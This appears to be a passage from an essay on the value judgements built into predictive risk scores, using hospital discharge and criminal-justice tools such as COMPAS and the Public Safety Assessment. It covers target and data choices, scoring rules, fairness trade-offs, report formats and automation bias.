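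No such check was possible for crime. The researchers had records of 25,918 felony cases, including later arrests, but nobody had recorded the offences that never came to police attention. They had to simulate offending under different assumptions, and whether the model should include location depended on the assumption. Using convictions instead of arrests would filter out some mistaken arrests but add the effects of prosecutors' and juries' decisions. Surveys can ask people about crimes they were never arrested for, but respondents may lie. A court that buys a risk score therefore relies on someone's view of how policing relates to crime, even if that person never wrote it down.

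### Whose records, and whose probability

A developer must also choose which people and which years to learn from, and this choice can affect what is predicted for an individual. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions in the Social World*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) trained two versions of a model that predicts income from American census data, one on a single year and the other on four years. The two were about equally accurate the following year, but their predictions differed by at least 10 per cent for around 10 per cent of people. They also cite research on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which models that performed almost equally well often gave predictions 20 to 40 percentage points apart for the same individual.

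Höltgen and Williamson argue that a person has no real probability for one model to estimate more accurately than another. Someone's risk of lung cancer, for example, is usually taken from how often people like them develop it. That figure changes depending on whether "like them" includes age, smoking, diet or country, and a detailed enough description fits only one person. Even the exact frequency for a narrow description can mislead. If two of the only three borrowers with a very favourable profile happened to default, a sensible lender would not want a model to learn that the risk for such people is two in three. Useful models smooth over such accidents by using similar cases, and the developer's choices affect which cases count as similar.

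On this view, the 12 per cent for the woman with pneumonia describes patients the model treats as similar to her. If the company had included household members' occupations, she might have received a different score because her daughter is a nurse, and both models could have been well calibrated.

Höltgen and Williamson prove that, as with calibration, a large enough sample will usually show how often a model errs in a finite population. A hospital can therefore have good evidence that a model works well on average, so prediction isn't arbitrary even if no patient has a true probability.

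Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein agree that individual probabilities are unknowable, but argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) that large disagreements between models need not last. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a risk of 0.30 and another gives the same patients 0.10. Once the outcomes are known, the share who deteriorated cannot match both figures. The developers can correct whichever model was wrong about the group, look for the next large group on which the models disagree, and repeat until the models nearly agree about almost everyone.

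Höltgen and Williamson object that methods of this kind assume a continuing supply of cases from the same stable population. The outcomes that settle the dispute come from past patients, and a new patient with an unusual combination of traits may not resemble any of them. The reconciliation procedure therefore works well for common types of patient but poorly for rare ones. Höltgen and Williamson make the same objection to the guarantees for omnipredictors. The reconciliation procedure also starts from an agreed set of data, so it cannot show which hospitals or years the data should have come from.

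The dispute matters for responsibility because a belief in real probabilities makes design choices look like technical steps towards a fixed target. Höltgen and Williamson quote the Austrian employment service, which defended a model for allocating job training by claiming that the model followed jobseekers' "real chances" as far as possible. If there are no real chances, a low average error is not enough to justify every choice that went into the model, and its designers have to justify those choices in other ways.

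### The treatment behind the outcome

Every outcome in a training set followed some treatment, and a model that ignores the treatment can be dangerously misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model trained on pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Asthmatics did die less often, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The prediction was correct for asthmatics who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

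The discharge model has a similar weakness, because the company could learn what happens after discharge only from patients whom doctors had chosen to discharge. If doctors kept the most worrying patients in for reasons missing from the database, such as confusion at the bedside, those who went home were healthier than their records suggest. The model will then underestimate the risk for a worrying patient with the same recorded details.

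Like Heo and colleagues' model, it covers only one of the two possible decisions. A high score is a reason to keep the woman in hospital, but the screen has no figure for the harm that staying might do her, so the clinician has to estimate that harm from memory.

Risk scores for bail have the same slant when they estimate only what a defendant might do if released. Detention can make people lose their jobs and homes, and it may also lead to crime. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen 2023) cites studies in which even short pretrial detention was associated with more offending later. Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of committing a crime within two years if released now, and a 26 per cent chance if he first spends a month in jail. A judge who sees only the first figure may detain him to prevent crime, but would need some other reason to detain him after seeing both.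 Neither display recommends an action, but a developer who leaves out the second figure makes detention look safer than it is.

### Predictions that make themselves true

People act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 200 seriously ill patients and can give all of them an intensive treatment. A model trained on patients who all received the treatment predicts a 60 per cent risk of death for half of them and a 20 per cent risk for the other half. The predictions are calibrated, so if everyone were treated, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would die. The doctors decide that the treatment is wasted on people with such poor prospects and withhold it from the first group, and 80 of that group die instead of 60.

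The hospital then checks the model by the measure that Heo and colleagues used, which is how often a patient who did badly had a higher score than one who did well. With ties counted as half, the figure is now 80 per cent. It would have been about 71 per cent if everyone had been treated, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more people have died.

A calibration check would show a problem, because 80 per cent of the high-risk group died when the model had predicted 60 per cent. But the hospital might conclude that the model is out of date and retrain it on recent cases. The new version predicts an 80 per cent risk for these patients, which is correct as long as doctors keep withholding treatment, and this makes the doctors' decision look wiser than before.

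In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues set out mathematically when a model can harm a group of patients while still discriminating well between good and bad outcomes. In their example, doctors stop giving radiotherapy to cancer patients with fast-growing tumours because a model correctly predicts that these patients will die sooner. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would help most. The model still distinguishes well between patients who die sooner and those who live longer.

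They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, patients with any given set of recorded characteristics have the same average outcome as before. In this sense the model was useless for making decisions, though it might still have spared some patients an unpleasant treatment that was doing nothing. A model that helps people should often lose calibration. If the ward keeps in every patient with a high score and they all recover, the model's risk scores will seem too high, and retraining it carelessly on these cases would lead it to score such patients as safe to send home.

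Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use an invented case to show how the same thing could happen in a criminal court. Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, is arrested for a drug offence and scored as high risk. Because of the score, the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. Another prisoner extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man for the gang. Anyone who later compares scores with outcomes will count the tool's prediction about Terrell as correct.

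Past decisions can also build such effects into a tool before any court uses it. Suppose judges once believed, wrongly, that men were more likely than women to reoffend, and so imprisoned more of them. If prison itself increases reoffending, the records will show men reoffending more, and a model trained on those records will treat being male as a predictor of reoffending. Comparing men and women who received the same sentence could reveal the mistake, given enough varied data. But Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no risk tool whose developers have accounted for this. They quote the creators of an influential British reconviction score, who acknowledged that their method "does not condition on the sentence given".

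They claim only to have shown that both links in the chain are plausible, not to have found a real case like Terrell's. They also accept that judges without software can make their own pessimistic predictions come true, perhaps in ways that are harder to detect. They propose that developers forecast the outcome under each available sentence. If the risk is 30 per cent with probation and 45 per cent after prison, the judge can see that the sentence itself affects the risk. Forecasting the outcome of each option would also correct the one-sidedness of the discharge screen, but it requires good evidence about what each option causes, which records of past decisions may not contain.

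### Can disclosure return the choice to the decision-maker?

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that machine-learning systems involve values much as human decisions do, because their designers have to make trade-offs. He draws on epistemic risk, which extends inductive risk from accepting a hypothesis to earlier choices that can lead to error. For a reoffending score, someone has to decide whether a breach of parole counts as reoffending, whether shoplifting counts as much as assault, and how many years to follow people after release. Biddle adds that such decisions can seriously affect people's lives and may harm some groups more than others.

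Someone who thinks predictions leave the values to the human can accept all of this but not the conclusion. A choice can have moral effects without anyone making it on moral grounds. The company may have chosen seven days because the hospital's database already reported readmissions that way. If the company tells the clinician exactly what the model predicts, she can take the limitations into account. On this view, the developer supplies a clearly labelled fact, and the clinician still makes the value judgement.

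The first part of the reply fits the cost proxy fairly well. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, and they had no evidence that anyone at the manufacturer thought Black patients' health mattered less. But choosing to predict cost rather than illness was partly a choice about whether the programme existed to save money or to help the sickest people. The manufacturer made that choice by following industry practice, whether or not anyone there saw it as a choice about values. After 2019, a developer who still uses cost to measure need can hardly claim that the effects are unknown.

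Disclosure is a weaker defence in this case because the doctors already had some of the information they needed. For patients above the 55th percentile, they saw material from medical records and insurance claims and could enrol anyone they thought would benefit. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Enrolling the same number at each score but picking them at random would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent, so the data contained useful information that enrolment barely reflected.

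This tests disclosure only indirectly, since administrative rules also affected enrolment and the doctors may not have understood the score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect undertreatment. A label reading "predicted cost, not predicted illness" might have made them more careful, but they would still have had to work out how ill each patient was, which the hospital had bought the software to do. Doctors can learn little from the average gap of $1,801 about whether a particular patient has cost less because she is healthy or because she could not get appointments. The software did not prompt doctors to consider anyone below the 55th percentile, so a label on the score could not have helped a sick patient whose low spending had put her there.

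A disclosed cut-off is much easier to undo than a disclosed choice of target, because a clinician who can also see the probability can apply her own threshold. She cannot turn a forecast of cost into a forecast of illness, because the screen doesn't show the information she would need. The hospital's managers can act on disclosure more easily, since they can ask for a different target before they buy the model.

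## Weighting errors and reporting results

After the software company has chosen a target and collected its records, it still has to decide what counts as a good prediction. It must give the computer a formula for how bad each error is and pick a measure for choosing among the models it has trained. Someone must then design the screen on which the clinician reads the result. These technical choices can favour one view of how bad missed deteriorations are compared with needless stays, before the clinician has met the patient.

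### The error costs inside a loss function

The loss that Heo and colleagues used in training, often called log loss, is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a penalty for each combination of predicted probability and outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability *p* can expect the lowest penalty by reporting *p*. The other common proper scoring rule is squared error, or the Brier score, which is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the prediction and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Neither formula has a term for beds or infections, so both seem neutral about how much harm different errors do.

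Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses of decision-makers with different thresholds. Suppose a large panel of clinicians has thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. A clinician with threshold *c* assigns a loss of *c* to a needless stay and 1 − *c* to a missed deterioration, so the two losses are in the ratio the threshold implies and add up to 1. The model gives the woman with pneumonia a probability of 0.12.

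If the patient would have been fine at home, the panel members with thresholds below 0.12 keep her in needlessly, and each loses *c*. These losses add up to 0.12²/2 over all thresholds from 0 to 0.12. If she would have deteriorated, the members with thresholds above 0.12 send her home, and their losses of 1 − *c* add up to 0.88²/2. Doubling these totals gives 0.0144 and 0.7744, which are the squared errors of the 0.12 prediction for the two outcomes. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains the general version of this calculation.

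Log loss corresponds to a panel with a different mix of thresholds. Its weight at threshold *c* is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.50, about 11 at 0.10 and about 101 at 0.01. Someone with a threshold of 0.01 thinks a missed deterioration is 99 times as bad as a needless stay, and log loss gives that person about 25 times the weight of someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. It gives the same extra weight to people with thresholds near 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that squared error and log loss can therefore rank the same forecasts differently.

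These weights affect training only when a model is imperfect, because a model that matched the actual frequency for every kind of patient would have the lowest possible loss under every proper scoring rule. Most models cannot do this, so they will have errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, warn that log loss puts so much weight on getting both extremes right that a simple model may do badly at both. They suggest concentrating the weight around the thresholds that users are likely to have. They expect this to help simple models most, because fitting a flexible model involves fewer compromises. A company that never discusses with the hospital how much each kind of error matters still trains its model with some weighting of those errors, usually the one built into its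 software's default loss.

Developers can also change the balance of errors through the data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers deliberately train many medical scores on a more even mix of outcomes than hospitals will see. Suppose 10 per cent of patients deteriorate, and the company counts each of them nine times so that the two outcomes balance. A well-fitted model's predicted odds then rise ninefold, so a patient with a 12 per cent risk gets a score of 55 per cent. A clinician who keeps in everyone scoring above 50 per cent is keeping in everyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, as a clinician with a 9:1 ratio would, though she may believe she is treating the two errors as equally bad. The company can convert the scores back into ordinary probabilities, but if it doesn't, it has mixed *m*:*h* into a figure that was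 supposed to be only *p*.

### Two calibrated models

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) observe in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the measure a company uses to choose its final model can differ from the loss it used in training. Suppose the company tests two candidates on 100 patients, 10 of whom deteriorated. Model A gives 30 patients a 0.30 probability of deterioration, and 9 of them deteriorated. It gives the other 70 a probability of 1/70, and 1 deteriorated. Model B gives 8 patients a probability of 0.75, and 6 of them deteriorated. It gives the other 92 a probability of 4/92, and 4 deteriorated. Both models are calibrated.

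One popular measure for comparing such models is AUC, or "area under the curve". Heo and colleagues use it to measure how often a patient who did badly scores higher than one who did well, counting ties as half. Another popular measure is accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, usually with a cut-off at 0.5.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
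| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.053 | B |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.236 | 0.210 | B |
| Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 | 90% | 94% | B |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.79 | A |
| Total harm, misses costing 9 and needless stays 1 | 30 | 38 | A |
| Total harm, misses costing 4 and needless stays 1 | 25 | 18 | B |

The last two rows follow from the clinicians' thresholds of 0.10 and 0.20. At either threshold, with either model, a clinician keeps the higher-scoring group in hospital and sends the others home. Model A leads to 21 needless stays and 1 missed deterioration, and model B to 2 needless stays and 4 missed deteriorations. If a missed deterioration is weighted 9:1 against a needless stay, the harm is 21 + 9 = 30 for A and 2 + 36 = 38 for B. At 4:1, it is 21 + 4 = 25 for A and 2 + 16 = 18 for B.

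If the company selects by squared error, it will sell model B, which suits the 4:1 clinician. If it selects by AUC, it will sell model A, which suits her 9:1 colleague. The models do equally well for someone who thinks a missed deterioration is about 6.3 times as bad as a needless stay (a threshold of about 0.14). The company's choice of metric therefore favors clinicians on one side of that ratio, even if nobody at the company has an opinion about it.

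Squared error favours model B because, in the panel of imaginary clinicians, B does less harm for thresholds between 0.14 and 0.75. That range is about five times as wide as the one where model A does less harm, between 0.014 and 0.14. Log loss gives more weight to the low thresholds at which A is better, so B's lead shrinks from 27 per cent to 11 per cent.

Half of the squared-error panel has thresholds above 0.5, so they consider a needless night in hospital worse than a missed deterioration. Few real clinicians would agree. Assel and colleagues objected to the Brier score on similar grounds in 2017, arguing that only a narrow range of thresholds matters in most clinical decisions. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) respond with versions of squared error and log loss that average only over a plausible range. This seems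 a clear improvement, but someone still has to set the range. For the two discharge models, an even average over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20 favours A, whereas one from 0.10 to 0.20 favours B. To choose between these ranges, the company would need to ask the hospital whether anyone there thinks a missed deterioration is more than nine times as bad as a needless stay.

For a calibrated model, AUC also depends on an average of decision losses, but the model's own scores determine which thresholds count. Model A's AUC reflects the losses of 70 imaginary users with a threshold of 1/70 and 30 with a threshold of 0.30. Model B's reflects those of 92 users with a threshold of 4/92 and 8 with a threshold of 0.75. Comparing the two AUCs therefore means judging each model by the losses of a different set of users. The statistician David Hand drew attention to this problem in 2009, and *Evaluating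 Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes his verdict that such a dependence "is absurd". AUC is better suited to cases where a hospital has to rank patients for a limited but unknown number of places, which is the use Flores and colleagues assign to it.

They also used a language model to review which measures researchers reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. At the third, which specialises in health, AUC was the most common. The Brier score appeared in less than 15 per cent of papers and log loss in less than 5 per cent. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight and can make a useless model look good. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to model A's predictions would send everybody home, including all 10 patients who deteriorated, and would still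 be 90 per cent accurate.

Sometimes one model is better for every user, and then choosing a measure requires no choice of values. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four forecasts of solar flares using a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecast's average loss at every threshold. The American weather agency's forecast did better than the Korean one at every threshold, so any user should prefer it. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin did better than the Korean one at thresholds up to about 0.30 and worse at those above 0.50. The Korean forecast did better than the Dublin one on squared error, but its log loss was infinite because it had at least once assigned zero probability to what then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to log loss for this reason, arguing that treating such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin" is a value judgement.

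If the company can combine A and B into a third model that is better than both, it should do so instead of choosing between them. But at some point it has to stop improving the model and sell it, and the remaining candidates may still suit different users. The company could then show the hospital a Murphy diagram and let it pick. That would return the choice to the hospital but not to the clinician, who will have only one model on her screen, which may have been chosen using someone else's ratio.

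### Two kinds of fairness in COMPAS

A measure of total harm doesn't show who suffers it, and error rates can differ greatly between two groups. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's highest court has also considered its use. In 2016, ProPublica journalists published an analysis comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over two years, and accused the tool of bias against Black defendants.

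Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data, counting scores above 4 as high risk. The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no recorded reoffending who had been classed as high risk, was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for White defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had been classed as low risk, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for White defendants. Yet COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups, because Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

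Chouldechova showed that these findings are connected. Let *b* be the share of a group who reoffend, called the base rate, and let *v* be the share of people classed as high risk who reoffend. Then

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − false negative rate).

If "high risk" means the same for two groups, *v* is the same for both. If their base rates *b* also differ, *b*/(1 − *b*) differs, so the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the predictions are perfect. In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants.

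A small example shows how this happens. Two groups have 100 defendants each, and a calibrated tool gives each defendant a probability of reoffending of either 0.6 or 0.2. In the first group, 75 people get the higher score and 45 of them reoffend, while 25 get the lower score and 5 of them reoffend. In the second group, 50 people get the higher score and 30 of them reoffend, while 50 get the lower score and 10 of them reoffend. The base rates are therefore 50 and 40 per cent. In the first group, 30 of the 50 people who do not reoffend had the higher score, a false positive rate of 60 per cent. In the second group, the rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. The false negative rates are 10 per cent in the first group (5 of 50) and 25 per cent in the second (10 of 40).

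The court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 33 per cent by moving about 33 of its high scorers, picked at random, into the low-risk class. But about 43 per cent of the first group's low-risk class would then reoffend, compared with 20 per cent of the second group's. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat "low risk" differently depending on the defendant's group, which equal error rates were presumably meant to prevent.

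Which kind of fairness matters more depends partly on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives one penalty to everyone rated low risk and a harsher one to everyone rated high risk. If the harsher penalty adds a year in jail, the Broward false positive rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend spend an average of 0.22 years (about 2.6 months) longer in jail than White defendants who would not reoffend. But some services use risk scores to decide who gets help. For a defendant who wants a place on a training scheme, a false positive may be helpful, and a false negative is the more worrying error. The developer may not know how a court intends to use the score.

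A probability has no false positives until someone sets a cut-off, so a developer who supplies calibrated probabilities largely leaves the court to decide what to do about unequal error rates. This is a good reason to supply probabilities. But the developer has still given calibration priority over equal error rates, and the court can equalise the error rates only by applying different cut-offs to the two groups, which American law may forbid if the groups are racial. The base rates also come from police and court records, so they may partly reflect where the police patrol.

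### Bands, flags and rankings

Many systems report a category instead of a probability. COMPAS, for example, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The false positive rates above count medium-risk defendants as high-risk, and counting only scores of 8 and over would give lower rates from the same data. The scores also rank a defendant against a reference group, so "high" does not mean that the person will probably reoffend.

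Showing bands instead of probabilities hides information that some users need more than others. Suppose the discharge screen shows "medium" for every probability between 0.05 and 0.15. On one day, 40 patients are in this band, 20 with a risk of 0.06 and 20 with a risk of 0.14. If the 9:1 clinician sees the probabilities, she will send the first 20 home and keep the others in, for an expected harm of 10.8 + 17.2 = 28. If she sees only "medium", she must treat all 40 alike, and the expected harm is 36 whether she keeps them in or sends them home. The 4:1 clinician is unaffected, because she would send all 40 home either way. By drawing the line at 0.15 instead of 0.10, the designer made the screen worse for the 9:1 clinician but not for the 4:1 clinician.

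A flag sorts patients into only two groups, and much of its influence is on decisions about the patients who don't have one. If the hospital flags everyone with a risk above 0.20, neither the woman with pneumonia nor a healthy 30-year-old with a risk of 0.01 is flagged. The 9:1 clinician would have kept the older woman in hospital, but now has no sign that the two patients differ and may take the missing flag as reassurance.

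Flags for rare events can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 2 in every 100 defendants commit a violent offence before trial, and those with a violence flag are three times as likely to do so as the average defendant. The flag is informative, but 94 out of 100 flagged defendants will not commit a violent offence. A judge who sees only "violence flag: yes" might reasonably guess a much lower figure.

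A ranked list shows the clinician which patients are at highest risk, but not how high their risk is. It may seem more neutral because it sets no cut-off, but the clinician cannot apply her own either, since the patient at the top may have a risk of 0.04 on a quiet day and 0.60 on a bad one. A list is most useful when the number of places is fixed, but that number affects which model is best. If the ward can keep in only 8 patients, model B will find 6 of those who would deteriorate, while model A will find between 2 and 3 on average because it does not distinguish among its top 30 patients. If the ward can keep in 30, A will find 9 and B about 7.

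Screens also tend to leave out how well supported a figure is. The company may have based one patient's 12 per cent on thousands of similar cases and another's on fifteen. If the clinician had to decide at once and wanted only to minimise expected harm, she could treat the two figures alike, because the decision rule uses only a single probability. But she can usually order a blood test, ask a colleague or wait until the afternoon, and these options are more useful when the figure is poorly supported. If the screen shows only "12%" for both patients, she can't tell which figure gives her more reason to look further.

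### Steele and Betz on coarse reports

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities assumes that scientists can choose the form of their reports. Katie Steele argued in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers often cannot report exactly what they believe. She extends Rudner's argument about accepting or rejecting a hypothesis to other forms in which scientists have to communicate results. Policymakers commonly want answers on a fixed scale, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. A scientist's actual opinion may be vaguer than the scale allows or fall on the border between two terms. She then has to decide which way to err, and the sensible way to decide is to consider what people will do with each answer.

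Suppose a doctor advising the discharge team thinks a patient's risk is between 0.13 and 0.18, and the form offers only "medium" up to 0.15 and "high" above it. Her evidence does not determine which box to tick. If she ticks "high" because a missed deterioration would be worse than a wasted night, she has used a value judgement to decide how to report her belief. Steele distinguishes this public decision from what the adviser privately believes. Even if the doctor's belief is free of values, ticking a box is an action with foreseeable effects.

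The argument is weaker for finer scales. If the form asked for a percentage, the doctor would still have to choose between 15 and 16, but the choice would rarely change what anyone did. The argument also applies differently to software. A program labels 0.151 "high" and 0.149 "medium" by applying a fixed cutoff. The designer makes the judgement earlier, when choosing that cutoff, and it then affects every patient. Unlike the doctor, the designer cannot make allowances for a patient who lives alone.

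Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until the remaining uncertainty no longer matters in practice. Besides attaching a probability, a scientist can give a range, say that something is possible, or state a result that holds only under a named assumption. The company might write, "If your patients resemble those in our test data, between 8 and 16 per cent of patients with this score will deteriorate." Betz thinks hedging can make a claim as secure as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia, which people take for granted whatever the stakes. Nobody then needs to weigh the consequences of the hedged claim being false. He cites the climate panel's reports as an example.

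Betz's strategy works best where there is room to state the hedges and time to read them. The company can list every assumption in its technical documents, and the hospital's statisticians can check them before the purchase. A clinician with twenty patients to see cannot work through twenty conditional sentences, and may not know whether a given patient resembles those in the test data. Someone has to shorten the hedged claim for the screen, and so faces Steele's problem of deciding which simplification would do the least harm. Betz's critics make a similar point about the climate panel, which also has to translate its findings for readers.

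Neither argument covers every case. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* concludes that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable when choices of method add little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the report. A well-tested model that shows percentages to trained staff may come close to this ideal, but a red triangle on a crowded screen does not, because its meaning depends on a cut-off most users have never seen.

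The label could also state the value judgement. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* draws on Gerhard Schurz's suggestion that scientists should accept hypotheses only hypothetically, if at all. A flag at 0.10 could read "keep in if you consider a missed deterioration at least nine times as bad as a needless stay". This is longer than "high risk", but it shows the clinician which value judgement she would be accepting.

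### When a flag becomes a recommendation

A flag that means "risk above 0.15" does not specify an action, but a clinician who knows the cut-off can sometimes combine it with her own values to choose one. The 9:1 clinician keeps a flagged patient in, because his risk is above her threshold of 0.10. Her 4:1 colleague cannot tell whether the patient's risk is above 0.20. If the patient is not flagged, the colleague can send him home, but the 9:1 clinician cannot tell whether his risk is above 0.10.

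A flag becomes a recommendation in effect when the hospital attaches a response to it. If ward policy is that flagged patients normally stay another night, "high risk" means "keep in" to the clinician. Even without a written policy, keeping a flagged patient in becomes the default if the discharge form requires a justification only for sending him home. Experiments can measure how often clinicians follow such flags, but the flags are advice even when clinicians ignore them. The attached response may be a smaller step, such as asking a pharmacist to check the patient's drugs. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes instead of a night in hospital, so the cut-off for flagging should be lower.

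The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, separates risk scores from decisions about how to respond to them. A foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed it. The tool uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

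The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. A 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour. On the scale for new arrests, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. The total of 6 out of a possible 13 converts to a score of 4. On the scale for failing to appear, he gets 1 point each for the pending charge and the conviction, which converts to a score of 3. He is not flagged for violence, because he has 2 of the 7 possible points and the flag requires 4.

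The scores are coarse predictions, not recommendations about whether to release him. Each jurisdiction turns them into recommendations with its own matrix, which has one score along each side and a level of supervision in each cell. The cell for scores of 4 and 3 might contain text message reminders in one county and weekly meetings with an officer in another. Some courts have used matrices that recommended against release for certain combinations of scores and charges.

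Under this arrangement, much of the weighing of errors happens in the matrix, which local officials write and the public can criticise. If a county decides that it is detaining too many people who would have come back to court, it can change the matrix without changing the tool. But officials can work only with the categories the tool gives them. Totals of 5 and 6 points both convert to a new-arrest score of 4, so a matrix based on the scores cannot treat them differently, and no county can raise the threshold for the violence flag from 4 points to 5 without altering the tool. By the time the judge reads the report, the foundation's designers have drawn the bands and the county has attached a response to each. The judge can still depart from the matrix, but she would then be overruling advice, much as if the software had recommended release or detention.

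## How decision-makers use predictions: automation bias

For responsibility to stay with the clinician, she has to treat "12%" as one piece of evidence among several and decide for herself. Psychologists have tested since the 1990s whether people do this, and have found that they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

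Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output. A clinician might keep a healthy man in hospital because the model used an out-of-date blood test, although the new result is in his notes. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. A clinician might send home a patient who is plainly confused because the model put the patient's risk at 3 per cent. If a clinician has no other evidence and relies on a well-tested model that turns out to be wrong, she has been unlucky and has made neither error.

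### Early experiments in aviation

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known early experiment on automation bias. Students performed a simple simulated flight task that required watching several gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid, unlike the gauges, was sometimes wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

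In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power after such a warning, not shut it down. A hospital therefore cannot reliably learn how its clinicians use a risk score by asking them.

### Why people defer to a system

Relying on a prediction saves the time and effort of checking it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study of radiologists, readers took an average of 13 seconds per examination with AI support and 21 seconds without it. With AI support, they also found 7 per cent fewer of the cancers but cleared 28 per cent more of the healthy women. Saving effort can be reasonable, since time spent on one scan is time taken from another. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence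 of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A clinician can check a blood pressure reading in a minute but has no quick way to check a predicted risk of 12 per cent.

People may also defer because they think the system is more likely to be right. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI output. Some said that it had helped them see something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Trainees who change a reading because they overlooked something may take a fresh look at the image, but they can change it out of trust without looking again.

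People also defer to advice they believe comes from other people. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that inaccurate advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice.

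A third proposed cause is diffused responsibility. People often try less hard at a task they share with someone else, and they may treat a computer as a colleague who is already keeping watch. Adding a second person didn't help in Skitka and Mosier's later flight experiments, where two-person crews did no better than individuals at noticing what the aid had missed. But participants made fewer errors when experimenters told them they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

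That result complicates the debate about who is responsible. Telling clinicians that the decision is still theirs may make them check more carefully, which would make the claim more true. A line in small print probably won't have this effect, since the participants in the experiment expected to have to explain their decisions to someone.

### Measuring the bias

Counting how often people agree with a system reveals little, because they might have made the same decisions without it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, give a simple model of this. A judge has a default decision for each case. If the output points to a different decision, she follows it with probability *J*, which they call her responsiveness. If the output matches her default in a share *a* of cases, her total rate of agreement is

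*a* + (1 − *a*)*J*.

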